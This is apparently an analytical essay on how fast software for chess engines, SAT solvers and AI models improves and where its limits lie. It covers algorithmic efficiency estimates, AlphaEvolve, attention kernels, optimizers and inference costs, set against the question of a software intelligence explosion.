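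In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, LessWrong user hippke (2021) later tried the reverse. Rebel 6, a strong engine from the 1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern server. It drew 18 and lost the rest. This implies that Rebel gained about 274 points from modern hardware, out of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on a 1994 processor and Stockfish on a modern one. By this measure, software accounted for 77% of the progress over about 25 years. For two versions of Stockfish eight years apart, the software share was 50% to 70%.

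These percentages depend on whether the hardware or the software is changed first. Rebel gained only 274 points from a faster computer, but Stockfish 8 lost about 550 when slowed to 1994 speeds. As with satisfiability, the newer program benefits more from fast hardware, so there is no unique way to divide the improvement between hardware and software.

A more useful measure for the question of an intelligence explosion is how much extra computation an old program needs to match a new one. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well, so software improvements alone halved the computation needed for a given strength about every 19 months. This estimate comes only from fast games, and the ratio could be different in slower ones.

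A statistical study seems to give a very different answer, but it is weaker evidence on this point than the experiments that change one factor at a time. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in their ratings, leaving only 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. But programs that ran on faster computers were usually also newer and better designed, so this kind of analysis can attribute software gains to hardware.

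### Is practical progress slowing down?

Gains seem to be getting harder to find in all three fields. Koch and colleagues report that each new idea in integer programming helps with a smaller share of problems than the last, although every release still brings significant improvements. In satisfiability, *Life span of SAT techniques* (2024) switched off individual techniques in a modern solver and tested it on competition problems from 2009 to 2022. On most years' problems, at least one reduced version solved more than the full solver. In chess, the Stockfish project tests more than 10,000 possible improvements a year, but according to *Chessformer* (2026), the 14 months between versions 16 and 17 added only about 46 rating points.

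But new approaches can still produce much larger gains. *Chessformer* presents a new network design for Leela Chess Zero, Stockfish's main open-source rival. The design added more than 100 points without making the network larger. Stockfish 12's neural network produced a similar gain. Stockfish 18 is also rated 3,692, above the rating of about 3,600 that Ken Regan estimated for perfect play. Rating lists aren't strictly comparable, but this suggests that his estimate was too low.

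AI systems have also started to do this work. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of five satisfiability solvers from a 2024 competition. In each of 70 rounds, the agents planned a change, rewrote the code and tested the result on the 2024 problems. Their best solver then solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, while the human-designed winner solved 334. The agents hadn't seen any of the 2025 problems.

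This was a real but modest improvement on one of the most heavily studied search problems in computing. The agents made the fastest progress in the first five to ten rounds, when they could combine the strengths of the existing solvers. They did consistently worse without some initial rules from people. But these were 2025 models, and GPT-6.2 Astra's results on planning problems suggest that newer ones can do better.

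Nearly all of these gains came while computers were getting faster, and researchers used the extra computing power to find them. Yu and colleagues tested each new solver on 800 processor nodes, and the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that growing computing power also made more advanced linear programming algorithms practical. The historical rates may therefore overestimate future progress if the stock of chips stays fixed. They could also underestimate it if AI greatly increases the amount of research, since few of these studies measured how much work each improvement took.

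## How fast is AI software improving, and where do the gains come from?

Researchers measure progress in AI software much like progress in chess engines. They fix a level of performance and track how much computation it takes to reach it. If one model needs 10^24 arithmetic operations to train to a certain test score, and a model released a year later needs only 10^23, training has become ten times as efficient. People usually call this algorithmic progress, though it includes gains from better training data. A lab's "effective compute" is the computation it uses multiplied by this efficiency gain. A lab that doubles the computation it uses and makes its software three times as efficient has six times the effective compute.

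*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* estimated that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months up to 2023. That is a nearly threefold reduction each year, which compounds to about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade.

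Newer estimates tend to be higher, and they disagree more. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the published range at 3 to 60 times a year. The top figure comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on a set of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then measured how quickly the compute needed fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

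The results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. A commenter argued that the wide spread showed the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in a particular number, and gave an overall guess of 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The commenter's own forecast was close to that guess, since they expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

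Ho returned to the subject in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review of the evidence for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Ho's best guess is that AI software becomes about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. But at that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho found this hard to believe because the two models' algorithms don't look very different.

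### Many small gains or a few large ones

Small improvements can produce a large gain when their effects multiply. If ten separate changes each let a lab get 20% more out of the same compute, the combined gain is 1.2^10, or about 6.2-fold, which is as good as one large breakthrough. Fifty-five such changes would produce the whole 22,000-fold gain.

Competitors in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible, have made dozens of separate improvements. METR (2026) sorted the record-breaking changes by the depth of the idea behind them. They ranged from real inventions, such as a new optimizer called Muon, to trivial changes, such as installing a newer version of a software library or lowering one setting from 30 to 15.

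Improvements often overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* with ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They tested changes to small language models, such as better optimizers and better ways of encoding word order. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplied together, the individual gains, including one from a newer type of network, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes at once gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

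Some overlap is expected, because two changes might both make training more stable, for example, which leaves the second less to fix. If ten gains of 20% overlapped to the same degree, the combined improvement would be about 3.4-fold instead of 6.2-fold.

Patel and Han (2026), in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, got a similar result for data. They trained small models on combinations of public model designs and public collections of training text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Training was 12 times as efficient with the 2025 text as with the 2019 text, and 3.7 times as efficient with the 2025 design as with the 2019 design. Multiplying these gains gives about 44-fold, but changing both at once improved efficiency by only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

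Gundlach and colleagues also included other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: threefold for better data, 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces, and twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. These brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 in the 22,000-fold estimate unaccounted for.

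### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing factor may come from changes that help more as training runs get larger. To look for such changes, Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes. One was an LSTM, the standard type of language model before 2017, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The other two were transformers, which use attention instead of a running summary. One had modern components, and the other lacked most of the improvements made since 2017.

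The LSTM fell further behind the modern transformer as the models improved. It needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap between the two transformers stayed about the same at every size.

In both designs, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks roughly as a power of the compute *C*. If it shrinks as *C*^−*p* for the LSTM and as *C*^−*q* for the transformer, with *q* larger than *p*, the transformer's advantage in compute efficiency grows in proportion to *C*^(*q*/*p* − 1). For example, if *q* is a quarter larger than *p*, a 10,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by ten. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measured curves to the much larger budgets of real models. They estimated that the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, and that even early transformers would have been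 352 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2023 budgets.

They found one other change whose benefit depends on scale, which is how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules nearly agree for small training runs and diverge for large ones. Switching to the newer rule gave about a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets, assuming labs had been following the older one, which is unclear for many models.

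The other changes contributed about 2.6-fold, so the total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. That is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold, but much closer to it than 76-fold is. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For small training runs of about 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold. Moore's law would have given about 32-fold in a decade, so hardware may have improved faster than software for anyone training small models.

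The weak point of the 2023 figure is that it extrapolates from LSTM experiments that all used fewer than 10^17 operations to budgets more than 100,000 times as large. A small error in the measured exponents would therefore change the result a lot. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when they made the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller. But very few people have tried to train large LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. Better settings have made a similar difference with optimizers. One study found settings at which SGD, a simple optimizer, trained transformers almost as well as its successor, Adam, which researchers had long believed was much better.

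I would therefore be wrong to treat 352 as a measurement.

 The direction of the effect is more secure than its size, because the gap was already growing within the range of the experiments.

Evidence of scale-dependent changes is weaker for recent years. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, checked whether extra training compute raised scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test more in later periods than in late 2022 and 2023. The estimated effect was larger in every later period, but never by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate change.

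### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

Scale-dependence matters a great deal for a software intelligence explosion, because it means that past progress came partly from growing compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. The gain over LSTMs can continue without any new discoveries, because larger compute budgets magnify the advantage that transformers already had.

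If the stock of chips stopped growing, this part of the trend would largely stop too. A lab would keep the benefit the transformer gives at the lab's current scale, but that benefit would no longer increase each year.

Progress on fixed hardware could still be fast. Excluding the two scale-dependent changes leaves only the 2.6-fold gain, or about 9% a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this as the lowest of four estimates of efficiency progress. But this estimate excludes the gain from inventing the transformer. If the extrapolation is right, a lab stuck with a 2017 budget would still have gained about 77-fold by switching from LSTMs to modern transformers. The rate of progress on fixed hardware therefore depends heavily on how often researchers can find another change that large, and one example is very weak evidence about that.

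Fixed hardware could also make such changes harder to find. Researchers usually test ideas in small experiments, where a change that would be very valuable at full scale may look useless. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Labs therefore need large test runs, which occupy many of their chips.

Ho concludes that this makes a software intelligence explosion less likely but not impossible, because automated researchers might find changes that work very well at existing compute budgets, or many small ones. Ho also notes that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

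### The cost of running a model

Running a model efficiently matters as much as training it efficiently, because it determines how many copies a fixed stock of chips can run. Labs rarely publish how much computation their models use, but they do publish prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how quickly running costs fell. It calculated the cost of a test by multiplying the price per unit of text by the amount of text the model read and wrote, so a model that generates more reasoning text counts as more expensive.

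For the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper chips. Limiting the analysis to open-weight models is meant to remove the effect of competition, since anyone can download and run them and sellers therefore can't charge much more than cost. For these models, the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell 4.6-fold a year. Computing costs fell 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of about 1.4. The remaining 3.2-fold is the estimated progress in software, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Competition mathematics gave almost the same figure.

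This is probably the most relevant estimate for a lab with a fixed stock of chips, but it rests on only 35 price points. Including every open-weight model, instead of just the best-value ones, made efficiency on the science questions appear to get slightly worse. The rate also depends on the models' level of ability. Among all models, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

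Some of the savings also require more training compute. A lab can train a small model for longer so that it matches a larger one but is cheaper to run. According to an estimate that Tadepalli cites, cutting running costs tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. That can be well worth it for a model that millions of people use, but a lab with fixed hardware has to take the extra compute from something else.

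Although existing abilities get cheaper over time, the cost of running the best models has been rising by 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and generate more reasoning text.

### Why the estimates disagree

The table shows how different the things that researchers measure are.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Training for image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
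| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training to predict text, up to 2023 | about 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training to predict text, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Training small models for easy tests, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open-weight models on science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold |
| Scher | Training to match earlier models on ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16- to 57-fold |

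Scher's estimate is so high partly because it concerns catching up to existing models. Once a lab has built a powerful model, others can train smaller models on its output, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability and took 3% as much compute to train. This looks like a 33-fold gain, but the figure leaves out the compute used to train the original. Distillation alone lets a lab with fixed hardware run more copies of an AI researcher, but it doesn't produce a model more capable than the best existing one.

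Researchers also disagree about the role of data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling everything except compute "algorithmic progress" is misleading. Labs have moved from raw web pages to filtered text, much of it now written by AI for the tasks they want their models to do. Patel and Han's experiment supports Millidge's argument for small models. They warn that filtering may help large models less, since large models have room to learn from mediocre text too, and that labs can't keep filtering the same web pages forever. But AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that automated researchers could improve data by trial and error.

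Many estimates also leave out most of the gains from post-training, the later stage in which models learn to follow instructions and reason through problems. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the first reasoning models improved on some tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies the usual threefold annual gain by another threefold from post-training, an informal estimate from Anthropic, to get ninefold a year. But reasoning models also use more computation when they run, so some of this gain comes from moving computation from training to use.

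The measured rate of improvement also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given score fell 11.7-fold a year in competition mathematics but 5.3-fold in science. Developers often tune their models for well-known benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is on other work.

Finally, some labs have better software than others. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth as much training compute. Repeating that gain every month would produce a 244-million-fold improvement in a year, but OpenAI may simply have had better methods already. In their 2024 estimate, Ho and colleagues assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated progress many times slower, and Ho accepts that the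 objection is potentially devastating.

Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving half the weight to running costs, to get a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5. This seems a more reasonable estimate of progress on fixed hardware than the 16- to 57-fold figures, which include distillation and the effects of larger budgets. The difference matters because uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model about whether software progress would sustain itself. All four estimates use data from 2025 or earlier, so they may not describe the current rate.

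## Which components of AI software still have room for speedups?

The components of AI software face different kinds of limits. Theorists have proved a few of these limits outright. Others are conditional, meaning the proof depends on a conjecture. Many are physical, such as the top speed of a chip. Nobody knows where the limit is for some of the most important components, including the optimizer and data preparation.

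### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication takes up most of a language model's computation, and engineers can speed it up by running it closer to a chip's peak speed or by finding methods that need fewer multiplications.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into operations the model needs. Training takes about six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each parameter (an adjustable number) that the model uses. NVIDIA's B200 chip can do at most 2.25 million billion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it could train a model that uses 10 billion parameters on at most 37,500 tokens per second. If it processes 15,000 tokens per second, its utilisation is 40%, and better code can make training at most 2.5 times as fast at the same precision.

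In 2024, Meta reported that its largest Llama 3 model ran at 38% to 43% of its chips' advertised peak speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21%, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts, which in theory leaves room for roughly a fivefold gain. The achievable gain is smaller because some chips can't reach their advertised peak. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that even one large matrix multiplication, an ideal task for the chip, ran at three quarters of the advertised speed on NVIDIA's L40S. If that is the limit, a program running at 40% of the advertised speed can gain only 1.9-fold.

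The other approach is to do fewer multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64 to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 49. For large matrices, the proved exponent of 9/4 allows much bigger savings in theory, since with 10,000 rows *n*^2.25 is 1,000 times smaller than *n*³. But methods with exponents close to that have had huge constant factors, and AI developers rarely use even Strassen's method, because it adds rounding errors and moves more data. Nobody knows how much of the theoretical saving can be achieved in practice.

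### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for better programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any version automatically. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
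2. A language model proposes specific changes to the code. A fast model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) supplies many ideas, and a stronger one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) supplies occasional better ones.
3. The system runs the new program, first on easy tests and then on harder ones if it does well.
4. Promising programs go into the database, which keeps a varied collection as well as the highest scorers.

The search needs thousands of proposals, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. In tests on matrix multiplication, results got worse when the researchers used only a small language model or kept starting from the original program instead of building on improved ones.

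AlphaEvolve searched for multiplication methods using the fact that a method with *r* multiplications corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of *r* simple tables. The starting program used gradient descent to look for short sums. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve altered the program's optimizer, starting values and measure of error, and added random noise. The scoring function rounded the results to whole or half numbers, so any method it accepted was exactly correct.

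The improved search programs beat the best known methods for multiplying 14 sizes of matrix. For 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers, the number of multiplications needed fell from 49 to 48, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. This is only a 2% reduction, and each complex multiplication normally takes at least three ordinary ones, so the method was no use for the real numbers in a neural network. Jean-Guillaume Dumas and colleagues soon found a version without complex numbers, but extra additions can easily cancel out a 2% reduction in multiplications.

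The gains in Google's own systems were more useful. Chips multiply large matrices in smaller tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing tile sizes that made an important kernel (a low-level program for one operation) 23% faster on average, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Engineers had previously spent months on this kind of tuning, and AlphaEvolve took days. The 23% and 1% figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%.

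AlphaEvolve also found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are still partly free, and the formula avoids some of this waste, recovering 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Not all of the gain helps AI, because the formula concerns ordinary processors and memory.

In a separate test, AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel by 32%. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future Google chip, although other design software independently found the same bits. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system in chip design, and that the financial company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are the developer's own success stories, and they don't show how often the system fails to find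 an improvement.

AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score the result. It is therefore very well suited to kernels, but much less so to a new training method if each test takes weeks on thousands of chips.

### Other low-level code

Engineers have heavily tuned matrix multiplication and attention, but a modern model also contains dozens of less familiar operations. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026) collects 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models and calculates the minimum runtime physically possible for each. A kernel can't finish until the chip has done the arithmetic and moved the data, so the minimum is whichever takes longer. For example, a B200 GPU can move 8 trillion bytes a second, so an operation that moves 80 million bytes takes at least 10 microseconds, however little arithmetic it involves.

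AI agents then optimised the code. Some solutions were 10 times as fast as the standard PyTorch version but still more than 10 times slower than the limit. Across all the test cases, the size of a speedup barely correlated with how close the code came to the limit. A large speedup is therefore weak evidence that the easy gains are gone, and may only mean that the original code was poor.

### Number formats

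A chip can do more arithmetic per second when each number has fewer bits. The B200 multiplies matrices of 4-bit numbers four times as fast as matrices of 16-bit numbers, and shorter numbers take up less memory. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, so formats such as NVFP4 give each block of 16 numbers a shared scaling factor.

The whole program usually speeds up by less than the arithmetic does. *Attn-QAT* (2026) trained models to tolerate 4-bit attention but found that converting everything to 4 bits didn't make attention faster on the B200 chip. Attention has a step between its two matrix multiplications, called softmax, that turns scores into weights by computing exponentials. The chip computes exponentials no faster than its predecessor did, and converting the weights to 4 bits makes this slow step longer. Using 4 bits in only the first multiplication did make attention faster.

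Speedups from using fewer bits per number will run out fairly soon. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Developers have to stop when the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in speed, and no theorem establishes where that happens.

### Attention

In standard attention, each token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The model compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, then takes an average of the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match the query best. With 100,000 tokens, comparing every query with every key takes 10 billion comparisons, and doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons.

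The FlashAttention programs made attention much faster without reducing the number of comparisons. They process the text in blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory, so they never have to write the full table of scores to slower memory and read it back. Engineers have rewritten the program for each generation of chips, typically making it 1.5 to 2 times as fast. *FlashAttention-4* reaches up to 71% of the B200 chip's peak 16-bit speed. Computing exponentials is now a bottleneck, so it approximates some of them with additions and multiplications.

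In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent work on attention kernels for seven days without human help. It explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. The final kernels were up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library. They reached 74% of the chip's peak, which leaves room for at most a 1.35-fold speedup at the same precision. For a newer kind of attention, the same method produced kernels up to 4.1 times as fast as an existing library, presumably because people had spent much less time tuning code for that kind.

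*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from an agent with some human help. People sent it 162 messages, mostly short questions such as whether a claimed limit came from the hardware or from the agent's own design. Its kernels were on average 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 across a wide range of settings, but only 1.10 times as fast on the shapes that real systems use. A program already at 71% of the peak can't become 1.46 times as fast, so most of the gain must come from settings where FlashAttention-4 was far from its best. An earlier agent working alone had stalled at half the speed of FlashAttention-3 after 133 steps.

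Human engineers are still improving attention too. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) report an average speedup of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4, though their version was slightly slower in one of the four kinds of test. All of these projects are approaching the same physical limit.

### Can attention avoid comparing every pair?

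In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved a conditional limit on how fast attention can be computed. Their result applies when the length of the queries and keys grows in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, the number of tokens. An algorithm can compute attention very accurately in close to *n* steps if the entries of the queries and keys are small enough. But if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true, no algorithm can do this for every input with larger entries in *n*^1.99 steps, or in *n* raised to any other fixed power below 2.

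That left open whether a fast method could guarantee a rougher answer. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) proved that it can't, under the same assumption. If all the values lie between 0 and 1, a program that always answers one half is never wrong by more than one half, and no algorithm with an exponent below 2 can guarantee a smaller error. This holds even if the keys are organised in advance or a few keys are known to receive most of the attention.

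The proof uses attention to find similar strings. Given two lists of strings of zeros and ones, it encodes one list as queries and the other as keys, so that similar strings get high scores. It then adds dummy keys that outweigh all the dissimilar strings together but are outweighed by even one similar string. As a result, even a very rough estimate of the output shows whether any pair is closer than a chosen distance. Repeating this for different distances finds a nearly closest pair, so a fast attention algorithm would also find such a pair quickly.

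Weeks after this paper came out, the hypothesis it assumes turned out to be false. But the limit still has support, because Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams had already shown that this closest-pair problem has a substantially faster algorithm only if the orthogonal vectors problem does. Chukhin explained that the algorithms that refuted the hypothesis don't speed up that problem. The limit on attention now depends on the orthogonal vectors conjecture. Given what happened to similar conjectures in October, the limit is less secure than it looked in the summer.

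Faster exact methods exist if the queries and keys have a fixed length *d*. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) gives one that takes about *n*^(2−1/*d*) steps. With a typical *d* of 128 and a million tokens, this saves at most about 10% of the steps, and constant factors would almost certainly cancel the gain.

Developers avoid the quadratic growth in computation by giving up the guarantee. A model can compare each token only with nearby tokens, or use a fast rule to select a few thousand that look relevant. With a million tokens, comparing each one with only 2,000 others cuts the number of comparisons 500-fold, not counting the computation needed to select them. These methods sometimes miss a token that matters, but real text is much more regular than the inputs in the proof.

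Another option is linear attention, which replaces the growing list of keys and values with a summary of fixed size. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but a million-bit summary can't preserve every detail of a text that contains more than a million bits of information. Some developers therefore combine linear and full attention. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, for example, uses full attention in one layer out of four.

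Speeding up attention matters more for longer texts. When the Beam model was pretrained, comparing queries with keys and averaging the values took only about 2% of the arithmetic, partly because tokens attended only to others in the same document. With hundreds of thousands of tokens, attention can take up most of the arithmetic.

### Optimizers

A better optimizer reaches the same error in fewer training steps. For a decade most developers have used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, or its relative AdamW. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. In 2025 Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW to reach the same error.

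Gains like this depend on how well researchers tune the old method. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned AdamW carefully and found that the best new optimizers were 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. If that trend continues, the largest models could benefit very little.

No known theorem limits how quickly an optimizer could train the networks that labs use. The modest gains since Adam suggest that optimizers are hard to improve, but they aren't evidence of a limit.

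### Generating text

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter the model uses. For a model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, that is 140 billion bytes, which a B200 takes at least 17.5 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic takes only about 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed. Memory bandwidth therefore limits a single conversation to about 57 tokens per second, while the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

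Serving many users at once makes much better use of the chip, because it can use each parameter it reads for every conversation in the batch. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only when the batch reaches about 280 conversations, ignoring the memory the conversations take up.

Caching lets a model store the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. To write a 1,000-token reply to a 1,000-token question, a model would process about 1.5 million tokens without a cache and about 2,000 with one. Every serious system already uses caching, so this 750-fold gain isn't available again. The cache also takes up memory, and the chip has to read it for every new token.

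Speculative decoding produces several tokens each time a large model's parameters are read. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which it can do without having generated the earlier ones itself. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. If each of four guesses has an 80% chance of passing, the large model produces 3.4 tokens per reading on average. With the right rule for accepting guesses, the output probabilities are exactly the same as if the large model had generated every token itself.

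But the large model also does arithmetic on guesses it then rejects. This adds almost no time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but with a large enough batch it can slow the whole system down. Speculative decoding is therefore more useful for making one AI researcher think faster than for running as many copies as possible.

Bandwidth physically limits how many bytes can be read per second, but the number of bytes needed per token can fall. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the bytes fourfold, and mixture-of-experts models read only part of the network for each token. Nobody knows how few bytes per token a model of a given ability needs.

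### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, so memory access also slows these runs. Slow attempts delay them too. If 511 attempts finish in two minutes and one takes 20, a simple system leaves most of its chips idle for 18 minutes. Asynchronous systems start new attempts in the meantime, but the model then learns from attempts made by slightly older versions of itself.

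*EngGPT2* (2026) reports average utilisation of 21% in pretraining and well below 10% in later training. This suggests that better engineering could make training much faster, though not ten times faster, because generation can rarely use all of a chip's arithmetic capacity.

Larger speedups may come from getting a model to learn more from each attempt. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information. If the model passes 1% of the time, the score carries only 0.08 bits on average, even when the attempt took 50,000 tokens. This limit is proven, but it applies only to the score. Feedback on each step of a solution can carry much more information, and nobody knows how efficiently a model could learn from it.

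### Searching for an answer

A model can also use more inference compute on a question by attempting it many times. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts, 87% after 200, and 95% after 300.

Returns fall off more gradually over a varied set of problems. If a tenth of the problems have a success rate of 10% per attempt, another tenth have 1%, another 0.1%, and so on, then each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly one more tenth of the problems within reach. A steady rise in the score therefore takes exponentially more attempts. Bradley Brown and colleagues found a pattern like this in 2024. A coding model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, a gain of about five percentage points for each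 doubling of attempts.

These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only if there is a way to tell which attempt that is. Software tests and proof checkers can often do this. Without them, a system might choose the most common answer, but this can fail even with many attempts. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

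Tree search can be far more efficient if the program can judge unfinished attempts. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Checking only complete proofs takes 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 steps. If a checker can approve each step before the model goes on, the average is 20 steps. For most research problems, nobody has a checker that can judge partial progress this reliably, and a poor one can discard the right path early.

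The quality of the model's guesses matters as much here as in chess. Blind guessing provably takes 1/*p* attempts on average, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so for problems with low success rates, doubling *p* halves the number of attempts. Labs can also train a model on its successful attempts so that it needs fewer later. There is no known limit on how good the guesses can become. On a fixed stock of chips, every extra attempt takes computation away from another question.

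### Data and evaluation

Data preparation includes removing duplicates and poor text, choosing the mixture of subjects, and writing new examples. Patel and Han's experiment showed that this work has given small models larger gains than design changes have. No theorem sets a minimum amount of text that a model needs. By adulthood, a person has probably heard or read fewer than a billion words, while the largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. The comparison is loose, because people also learn from their senses and start with a brain shaped by evolution, but it suggests that models could learn much more from each example.

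Statistics sets a firm limit on how much researchers can speed up evaluation, which determines whether a change has helped. Suppose two models each get about half of a test's questions right, and one is truly better by one percentage point. If they answer separate sets of questions, researchers need about 20,000 questions per model for the gap to be twice the standard error. If both models answer the same questions and disagree on 10%, about 4,000 questions are enough. More careful design can reduce the number further, but reliably detecting tiny improvements will always take a lot of testing.

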